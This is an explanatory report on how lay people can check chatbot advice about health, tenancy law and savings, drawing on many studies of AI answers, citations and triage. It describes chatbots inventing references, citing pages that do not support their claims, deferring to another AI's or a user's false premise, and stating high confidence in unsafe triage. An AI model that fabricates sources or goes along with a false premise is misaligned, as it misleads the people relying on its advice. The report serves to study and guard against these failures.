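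The teams were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the right AI when there was one. They rarely passed up a correct AI answer. But when a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The agreeing AI seems to have reinforced a mistake that the players might otherwise have dropped. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer of their own more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% in general.

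Stated confidence didn't help the players decide between two AIs, because picking the more confident one when humans and AIs disagreed worked about as well as guessing. The players did improve with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, they chose the right one 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. But quiz players know a lot about the subjects and find out how they did after each round. Someone asking two chatbots about a lump or a rental contract has neither advantage, and may believe whichever one agrees with what they already thought.

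### Should the second AI see the first one's answer?

Disagreement between two models is stronger evidence than agreement. In the worked example with shared errors, disagreement lowers the chance that the first answer is right from 90% to 50%, while agreement raises it only to 93.5%. The value of agreement also depends on how correlated the two models' errors are on that kind of question, which a user can't find out. Disagreement between two good models is a reason to stop and look further, whatever the correlation.

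A user who wants to see where two AIs disagree should ask the second one without showing it the first answer, because it may simply accept that answer. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) shows this effect on medical questions. When AI agents consulted one another before voting, unanimous votes became more common in all 30 specialties examined, and so did unanimous votes for a wrong answer. Agreement became a poorer guide to which answers needed a human's attention.

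Showing the second AI the first reply can still help, because it can then comment on the particular claim the user is worried about. Two long replies written separately may cover different points, so that neither confirms or contradicts the other. None of these studies had lay users try both methods with real requests for advice. But a user can get most of the benefit of both by asking the second AI the same question first, and showing it the worrying claim only after it has answered.

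When AI answers agree, evidence is more useful than another opinion. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) took medical exam questions on which eight AI answers had agreed and asked the questions again with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. Wrong answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases, and right answers in 3.3% to 5.5%. A change was therefore a good sign that the first answer had been wrong, but most wrong answers did not change.

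When two AIs agree, the user can also ask them about the opposite claim. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a person can see that without knowing the answer. The tenant could ask in one chat whether a landlord's honest mistake removes the penalty for an unprotected deposit, and in another whether the penalty applies despite an honest mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the test. For the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers looked like those of two models that were right.

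## What does checking the sources catch?

When two chatbots agree on a wrong answer, only outside evidence can expose the mistake, and the source the answer cites is usually the easiest to find. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. For someone who wants advice, the last question becomes two, whether the source is official and up to date and whether it applies to them. The table applies all four questions to the tenant with the unprotected deposit.

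| Question | The tenant's version | Can a lay user settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence: is there such a source? | Is there a Housing Act 2004? | Nearly always |
| Support: does it say what the chatbot says it does? | Does the Act set a penalty of one to three times the deposit? | Usually, if the text is free and readable |
| Authority: is it official, and in force here and now? | Is that still the penalty in England? | Often for statutes and official guidance, rarely for court decisions |
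| Coverage: does it apply to this case? | Does the Act protect this kind of tenancy? | Sometimes |

Even in this simple case, checking the source can mislead a tenant. The Housing Act 2004 originally set the penalty at exactly three times the deposit, and the Localism Act 2011 changed it to between one and three times. A tenant who read the original text would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had made a mistake. The UK government's legislation website offers both versions, so the tenant has to notice which one is open. Whether the Act applies to someone is even harder to check. For example, it doesn't protect a lodger who lives in the landlord's home, and a lodger who read only the sentence about the penalty would not find that out.

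In medicine, a lay reader can see who published a page and when, but needs training to judge whether a study was well designed or whether its patients were similar enough to the reader.

### Invented references

Without a search tool, a language model can produce a plausible author, journal and year for a paper that nobody wrote. Tiller and colleagues measured how often chatbots' references were accurate in an audit published in BMJ Open in 2026. In February 2025 they put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots and also asked for lists of scientific references. Eickhoff (2026) reports in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* that the team requested ten references at a time and that none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. The median completeness score was 40%.

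The errors behind that score included wrong authors and broken links as well as papers that did not exist, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the references were invented. The models are also old, listed by PsyPost as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. And the researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, this may have made bad answers more common than in ordinary use.

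Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, from August 2026, found invented references at rates of 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which reduced the risk of a misleading reference but also gave readers less to check.

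Rates like these depend heavily on whether the model can search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, an audit in neurocritical care, tested models without document retrieval and warns that this doesn't reflect the best available set-up. A chatbot that has just fetched a page can link to it, so made-up sources are much less of a problem when search is on.

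Whether a source exists is also the easiest thing for a lay user to check. For a medical paper, they can paste the full title in quotation marks into a search engine or PubMed, a free index of medical research. Searching for the title works better than clicking the link, because a real paper may have a broken link. If the title doesn't turn up, the advice could still be right, because the chatbot may have learned a correct fact from thousands of pages and then made up a reference for it. Audits of references count the bad ones but don't measure how often those come with bad advice, so they don't show how much bad advice this check would catch.

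### Real pages that don't support the claim

Whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the answer are separate questions. *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, sorted citations into four groups: real sources that contained the information, real sources that didn't, invented sources that didn't, and links that led to a different page from the one cited, where the information still appeared.

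The main audit of whether cited sources support AI medical answers is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. A program asks a model a medical question and requests sources. It splits the answer into statements and downloads the pages that the model cited. Another language model then judges whether any of those pages supports each statement. The researchers ran this on seven models and 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

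Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. An AI judge can also make mistakes about whether a source supports a statement. In the 2024 version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors about 88% of the time.

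A newer audit suggests that the problem persists, although it covered technology companies rather than medicine or law. Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that the search engine Perplexity had attached to factual claims about 210 companies. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that 34.7% of the citations led to pages that would not open or that contained none of the figures in question. Only 44.3% of citations about who runs a company passed. The 34.7% includes pages that would not open, so the rate for pages that open but don't support the claim must be lower.

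Paid legal research tools do not solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products that retrieve real documents gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. The study's definition of hallucination includes citing a real source for something it doesn't say. In the Colombian benchmark, where the models had no web access, real but wrong citations outnumbered invented ones 28 to one.

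These numbers are a better measure of the citations than of the advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong and 500 are not fully supported by their sources. In the best case, all 100 wrong answers are among those 500, but the check still flags 400 of the 900 right answers, a false alarm rate of 44%. A flagged answer then has a 20% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for any answer before the check. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* similarly criticized the chatbots' transparency but found no clinical errors in the 22 answers about a wrist injury from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity.

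A user who finds no support for a claim should therefore treat it as unchecked, not as false. A page that contradicts the claim is stronger evidence of an error. For example, anyone could catch the wrong labetalol starting dose in Warren and colleagues' experiment by comparing it with the one in the drug's leaflet. Claims with a figure, a date or a quotation are the easiest to check this way, because the user can search the page for the exact text and read the surrounding paragraph.

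### Looking up a court case

Legal answers often cite court decisions. A US citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up, is at 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, which is page 443 of volume 678 of the Federal Supplement, third series. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains how to look up a citation on CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The user pastes one citation at a time into its Citation Lookup page, which opens the case if the database has it. For English cases, the National Archives runs the free Find Case Law service.

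The check needs to cover the names of the parties as well as the numbers, because one of the invented cases in *Mata* carried a page reference that belonged to a real, unrelated decision. A failed search doesn't prove that a case was invented, since a very recent or unpublished decision may be missing from the database.

Finding a cited case shows that it exists, but not that it has been described accurately. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and he records misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones. The entry for a November 2025 decision by the UK's Upper Tribunal lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. Checking only whether each case cited in that filing existed would have exposed one of the five problems.

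To find the other four, someone has to read the judgments, and a lay reader can easily misread them. A judge usually sets out both sides' arguments before deciding, so a sentence that seems to state the law may be an argument that lost. An appeal decision may also include an opinion from a judge who disagreed with the result. Quotations are easier to check because the words are either in the judgment or they aren't, but a missing quotation doesn't show whether the point itself is right. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. In a similar case in 2025, an Oregon court called it a cover-up when someone deleted fake cases but kept the propositions they were meant to prove. A chatbot user can innocently end up in the same position by telling the chatbot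 that a case doesn't exist and accepting a new citation for the same rule.

A real case that matches the chatbot's description exactly may no longer be the law, because a higher court has overturned it or a later decision has weakened it. The text of the old judgment doesn't show this. Lawyers check by paying for a subscription to a citator, an index that tracks how later courts treated each case. Free Law Project is building a free one, but it was not ready in November 2026. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A lay user can check for free whether a US case exists, and with effort whether it supports the chatbot's claim, but can hardly check whether it is still good law.

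### Invented cases in court

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people without lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October and found that 885 of 1,492 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported in March 2026 that US courts had fined at least 24 people without lawyers.

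The 59% doesn't show that people without lawyers are more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. The total is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed during the year in two California counties. Given that volume, Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases. But the database includes only those in which a court noticed and discussed the problem. In court, opposing lawyers and clerks look citations up. Someone deciding at home whether to sue has no such check, and if an invented case persuades them to give up a good claim, the mistake will never appear in the database.

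The number of filings in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Tests of the models show less steady progress. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations* found that GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, invented 6.57% of its legal citations, a significant step back after early GPT-4o models had improved. At that rate, a document with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one invented case, if the errors are independent. The researchers also found that newer models cite more cases and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

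### Citations reassure people who don't read them

A citation may raise people's trust before they look at the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 people in March 2024, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each person asked ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. The citations were small numbers that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them.

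ChatGPT had not used any of these sources. The researchers cut its answers to three sentences, searched Google for the shortened text, and attached the top results as citations. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, they replaced these with links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13. The paper presents this as evidence that even irrelevant citations raise trust, but the margin of error is large enough that the gain could easily be zero. There is firmer evidence that citations raised trust even though most people had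 not looked at them.

People checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. The study counted moving the mouse over the number to see the address as checking, which is much less than opening and reading the page. Those who checked gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that doubtful people check more, but the study can't separate that from any effect of checking itself. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference), so seeing the address may have been enough to cancel the false reassurance. Their trust in the chatbot's next answers did not fall.

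Trust was already high and rose modestly. Kim and colleagues found that links raised confidence more, even though most of their participants never opened them. Neither experiment suggests that a citation helps people much if they see it but don't open it.

### When a search makes a false claim look true

A user may skip the cited page and search the web for the claim instead. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on news in five experiments. They took popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, had professional fact-checkers classify them, and asked US adults whether each was true. In two experiments, one group searched online before judging and another did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

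| Experiment | Design | Change in share calling false articles true | Change in share calling true articles true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Same people, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people, Covid-19 articles, June 2020 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

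Searching raised belief in false articles every time. It also raised belief in true ones, although the gains in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. In comparisons between separate groups, searching mostly made people more likely to believe whatever they had read. When people had already judged an article, searching was more likely to mislead them than to correct them. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had rightly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

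In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results people saw. Of those who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true article. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites. It neither rose nor fell among people who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers note that this comparison can't prove the results caused the belief, because people chose their own search terms.

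The results varied widely with the search terms. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article predicted an "engineered famine". Searches about it that used "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of those that used both words returned at least one.

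Aslett and colleagues explain this with the idea of a data void, a topic or phrase on which search engines have little reliable material to show. Reputable outlets seldom use the unusual wording of a false story, and fact-checkers may take weeks to cover it or never do so. Low-quality sites copy stories from one another, so the reader sees several pages that agree and mistakes them for independent sources. By Goldman's test, agreement among sites that copy every such story is no evidence that the story is true.

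But for most questions about advice, such as those on deposit law or blood pressure drugs, search engines find plenty of reliable material. These experiments also didn't involve a chatbot's answer. The risk is greater with a new supplement, an investment scheme or a clinic that promises an unusual cure, because the seller may have written most of what a search finds. Search terms matter for ordinary questions too. A tenant who searches for "landlord honest mistake no deposit penalty" is looking for pages that agree, while "penalty for unprotected deposit England" doesn't favour either answer.

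### Reading laterally

Media literacy teachers recommend a more specific kind of search called lateral reading. The reader leaves an unfamiliar page almost at once and opens new tabs to find what independent sources say about its publisher. Nieman Lab describes this as searching horizontally instead of scrolling down. This check comes before asking whether the page's claims are true, so it doesn't require the reader to judge the medicine or the law.

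The method comes from watching professional fact-checkers. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) compared how ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated websites. One task used pages from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that split from it. The names and websites look equally official. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and were often misled by logos and domain names. The fact-checkers left the page quickly and reached sounder conclusions in a fraction of the time.

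Fact-checkers differ from students in many ways, so that study couldn't show that the habit was responsible or that others could learn it. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, with 499 high school students in one US school district. Some classes had six 50-minute lessons on the method, and the researchers compared them with matched classes that had none. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible. However, the classes weren't assigned at random, and six lessons are more than most adults will ever have.

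In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022), Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues showed posts about science to 5,387 adults in two online experiments. A pop-up advised some of them to check other websites and look past the first search results. The pop-up made people more likely to do so, but it improved their accuracy in judging the posts only when they didn't already know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy overall.

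Lateral reading, in which the user searches for the publisher's name, helps with judging authority because it can show whether a page comes from a regulator, a charity or someone with a product to sell. It can't find an error on a respected site, show that a good page is out of date, or check a claim that has no source. It avoids the worst of the problem Aslett and colleagues found, because the user doesn't search for the wording of the false claim. The search can still mislead the user if the publisher has filled the web with praise for itself.

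### When the answer and the page share an origin

A user who opens the page a chatbot cites can check whether the chatbot reported it correctly, but not whether the page is right. If the chatbot took an outdated penalty from a law firm's neglected blog, the user will find the same penalty there and feel reassured. To check the rule itself, the user needs a page that would contradict the chatbot if its answer were wrong.

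AI-written pages make independent sources harder to find. The AI Downside describes a second audit of Perplexity, in which Trellner Research found three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made pages recommending software, written for AI search engines to pick up. The sites had become the third-largest source for Perplexity's product recommendations. A user who followed the links to them would have found real pages that said what Perplexity reported, but would have learned nothing about the software.

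Pages that look like journalism can have the same fault, and so can reports from respected firms. Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026) describes a site that in two months quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a publication by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, that turned out to be full of AI hallucinations. Someone who used it to check a chatbot's claim might have been comparing one AI invention with another.

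The user can often avoid this problem by going to whoever made the rule or is responsible for the fact. That means reading the amended Act on the government's website for the deposit penalty, the leaflet in the box for a medicine, and the bank's own price list for a fee. Nobody has measured how much this improves on opening the chatbot's links, but it is preferable because the tenant's £1,000 to £3,000 depends on what the Act says, however many other pages repeat the figure.

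## What if the error lies in the question or in what was left out?

Suppose the tenant with the £1,000 deposit reads the amended Act on the government's website and finds that the chatbot described the penalty correctly. The advice is still wrong if the tenant never mentioned being a lodger in the landlord's own home, because the Act doesn't protect such lodgers. Asking again, or asking a second chatbot, is unlikely to expose the mistake if the tenant still leaves out that fact.

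An answer can fit the question but not the person for reasons other than a missing fact. The question may contain a false premise, such as the wrong figure for a tax allowance. The user may slant the description, for example by adding that a friend thinks the pain is nothing serious. Or the chatbot may omit a warning or an exception that matters to this user, who cannot tell that anything is missing.

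### What people told the chatbot in the Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared how well chatbots do when given all the facts with how well people do when using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults read one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so people had to work out what mattered.

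The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the web. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
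| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one afterwards | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right course of action | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

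On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, and about 69% of the time when they had only what a user told them. Missing facts probably explain much of that drop, although some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms.

The larger loss came afterwards, when many people left the right condition out of their final answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users then named, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

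The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, but still did so in no more than about 48% of answers. It also named dangerous conditions more often. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

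The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two users described bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

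These people had every relevant fact in writing and still left some out. People with real symptoms have to notice them first, but they can answer questions that no written scenario covers, and they may try harder than a volunteer paid £2.25. The trial is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in ordinary use.

### Do newer models still need the missing facts?

All three models in the trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Tests without people can't settle this, since an AI playing the patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a newer system with patients in a primary care clinic. But a system designed for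 diagnosis may question people more thoroughly than the general chatbot they use at home.

In a study published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, Rao and colleagues assessed 21 AI models on the early stages of a diagnosis separately from the final stage. They took the models, including the then-latest versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, through 29 standard patient cases step by step, Medical Economics reports. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the US hospital group that led the study. But when the models had to list the possible diagnoses, every one failed more than 80% of the time, 2 Minute Medicine reports.

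That contrast exaggerates the effect of missing information. Only fully correct lists counted as successes, so a list that omitted one possibility scored the same as a useless one. Listing every plausible diagnosis is also harder than naming the most likely one. Still, a chatbot's list of possibilities is most likely to have a gap at the early stage, when a person has just noticed a symptom.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing facts more directly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and the researchers tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They asked ChatGPT Health how urgently the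 patient needed care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

Adding the findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. The gain was largest for patients who could safely stay at home. It recommended more care than they needed 95% of the time from symptoms alone and 34% of the time with the findings. For example, it told a man with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 attempts, but in none of 16 when the message included a negative strep test. Someone at home usually has no test results to add.

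The findings did not help with emergencies. ChatGPT Health told 52% of emergency patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to hospital at once. The rate was 56% with the findings and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these cases were asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it never understated the urgency.

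OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse Today. The first objection has some force, because the prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompt and also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it, keeping the facts the same. The table shows how many of 12 replies sent each emergency patient straight to hospital. Two AI judges classified the free-form replies and sometimes disagreed, which explains the ranges.

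| Emergency | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's wording, free reply | Patient's wording, answer by letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis with lab results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 to 6 | 12 |
| Asthma attack with measurements | 12 | 7 to 8 | 12 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of replies with too little urgency | 17% | 50% | 21% |

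The free replies were less dangerous than you would expect from the 50% figure. When the ketoacidosis case came without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to hospital if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe and disagreed that the asthma case required an immediate trip to hospital.

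So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot endangers someone in ordinary use. But the newer models still depended on being given the facts. When the message included measurements, 85% of their free replies across all 60 cases were within the range doctors had accepted, compared with 73% when it didn't. And a reply telling patients to check their ketones works only if they have a meter and act on the reading.

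Stated confidence gives little warning of such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency in 23 replies. They stated high confidence in all 23, and in 96% of their ratings overall.

### A friend's opinion or a doctor's letter

A question can contain all the right facts and still bias the answer. In half of Ramaswamy and colleagues' tests, the patient also passed on someone else's opinion. Some were falsely reassuring ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and others falsely alarming. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, adding an opinion raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). In clear cases, it had no significant effect.

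According to the paper's summary, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow (21 of 40), and eight of the 40 shifts happened without any added opinion. Of the 32 that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range doctors accepted. A relative who plays down symptoms can therefore change the advice, but in this test that happened mainly when the decision was already close.

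Chatbots may be even more likely to accept an error when it appears in an official document. In a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Omar and colleagues gave 20 models real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and short cases written by doctors. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, but almost 47% when it appeared in hospital notes and 9% when it appeared in Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT models did best, while the worst model accepted 63.6% of the false claims. Models were more likely to accept a false claim when the user posed as a senior clinician and endorsed it.

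The basic prompt asked the models to point out anything medically incorrect, as a user might after pasting in a hospital letter. With this prompt, they caught only about 53% of the errors in hospital notes. Klang, one of the study's leaders, attributes the difference in results between hospital notes and Reddit posts to how the claims are written. But popular myths may also be easier to catch because the models were trained on articles debunking them, whereas nobody has written about an error a researcher has just invented.

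Few real discharge notes contain a planted error, so a patient has good reason to trust theirs. The larger risk is that the patient copies a figure or a diagnosis wrongly and the chatbot bases its advice on the mistake without pointing it out.

### The £25,000 allowance

In September 2025, the consumer group Which? asked six AI tools how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". The question contained an error, because UK savers can pay at most £20,000 a year into Isas, accounts whose returns are tax-free. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

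ChatGPT seems to have been capable of giving the right figure. In a separate test, Which? asked it where to put a lump sum of £25,000, without mentioning an allowance. It suggested paying £20,000 into a cash Isa, which it correctly described as the annual limit, and putting the rest in a savings account. The false premise may have kept ChatGPT from using the right figure in the earlier answer. But this evidence is only one answer to each question, and either might have been different on another day.

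A saver who wrongly believes the allowance is £25,000 has no reason to question a chatbot's advice on how to invest that amount. Asking for sources might not help, because every page the chatbot cites about funds or interest rates could be accurate. The chatbot took the £25,000 figure from the question, so the saver needs to look up the allowance separately.

### Exceptions and warnings that don't appear

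The Which? experts also found answers that left out a necessary condition. Some UK broadband providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without a penalty if their connection is slower than promised. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said customers could leave any contract without a penalty. Customers whose provider has not signed could be charged if they followed that advice. The tools also often overlooked differences between the laws of the UK's nations, and many legal answers did not suggest consulting a professional.

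Which? later tested whether five free AI tools would ask for missing information. When researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, all five asked for their salary, and three also asked about their deposit. But when researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without naming a country, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information that didn't apply in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini said insurers look back 60 to 180 days, whereas UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years.

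A chatbot has to ask for a salary before it can calculate a mortgage, but it can write a complete answer about insurance by assuming a country instead of asking for one. The user then can't tell from the answer that there was a question to ask. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with web search on gave different results.

Adding facts can also make a warning disappear. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' scenarios, a patient described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line all 16 times when the message contained only the symptoms. It displayed the link none of the 16 times when the message also included normal blood test results, even though those results did not make the patient any safer.

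Newer models still miss warning signs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing and lung problems, and examined 50 high-risk replies from each. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 88% of these replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 78% and Grok 4.1 in 68%. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of its replies, compared with 22% for Grok.

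### Four questions to ask about the question

A user can try to bring out what is missing before acting on the answer. The table shows how the tenant might do it.

| Check | What the tenant could ask | What it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restating the facts | Which facts about my case did you use, and which did you assume? | A false belief that the tenant stated as a fact |
| Asking what is missing | What else do you need to know before you answer? | A fact the chatbot doesn't think of |
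| Asking what would change the answer | Which facts would mean that I am owed nothing? | An exception the chatbot doesn't know |
| Taking the other side | My tenant says I owe a penalty for an unprotected deposit. What is my best defence? | A fact that helps neither side's argument |

**Restating the facts** relies on what the user knows best. A British traveller who asked for the chatbot's assumptions might see "you live in the US" and correct it at once. But the saver would see "your allowance is £25,000" and agree, because he already believes it. To catch a false premise, the user has to ask about it first, for example by asking how much anyone can pay into an Isa this year before asking how to invest the money.

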